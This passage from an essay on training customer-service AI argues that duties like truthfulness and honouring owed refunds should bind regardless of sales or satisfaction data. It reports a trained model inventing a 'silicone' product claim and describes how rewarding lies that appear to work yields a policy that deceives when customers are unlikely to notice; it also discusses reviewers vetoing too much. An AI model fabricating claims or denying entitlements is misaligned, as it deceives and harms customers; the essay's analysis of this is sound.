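Some duties, such as telling customers the truth and treating them lawfully, should bind the company regardless of the outcome data. El and Zou note that Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive or unfair sales practices. One of their trained models described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A seller can't defend an invented claim by showing that it increased sales.

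A guest who is owed €300 has a claim to it even if she is happy with the reply that denied it, and a higher average satisfaction score among other guests doesn't compensate her. So the argument doesn't depend only on the law or on outcome records tending to miss successful lies.

A rule against false statements may, in rare cases, block a reply that would leave everyone better off, but the company has no measure that could reliably identify those cases. If it rewards lies that appear to work, it will train a policy that lies whenever customers are unlikely to find out.

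A more practical objection is that reviewers can come to veto too much. If they block every statement that isn't certain, the AI can't give a guest a useful estimate of when her money will arrive. If they also veto replies for tone, their personal habits become rules. The binding duties should therefore be few and specific enough to check against records. The rental company's AI might have to state only what the booking and payment records support, say when a date is an estimate, complete every identity check, and never deny a refund the guest is entitled to. Outcomes and reviewers' preferences can then decide between replies that meet those conditions.
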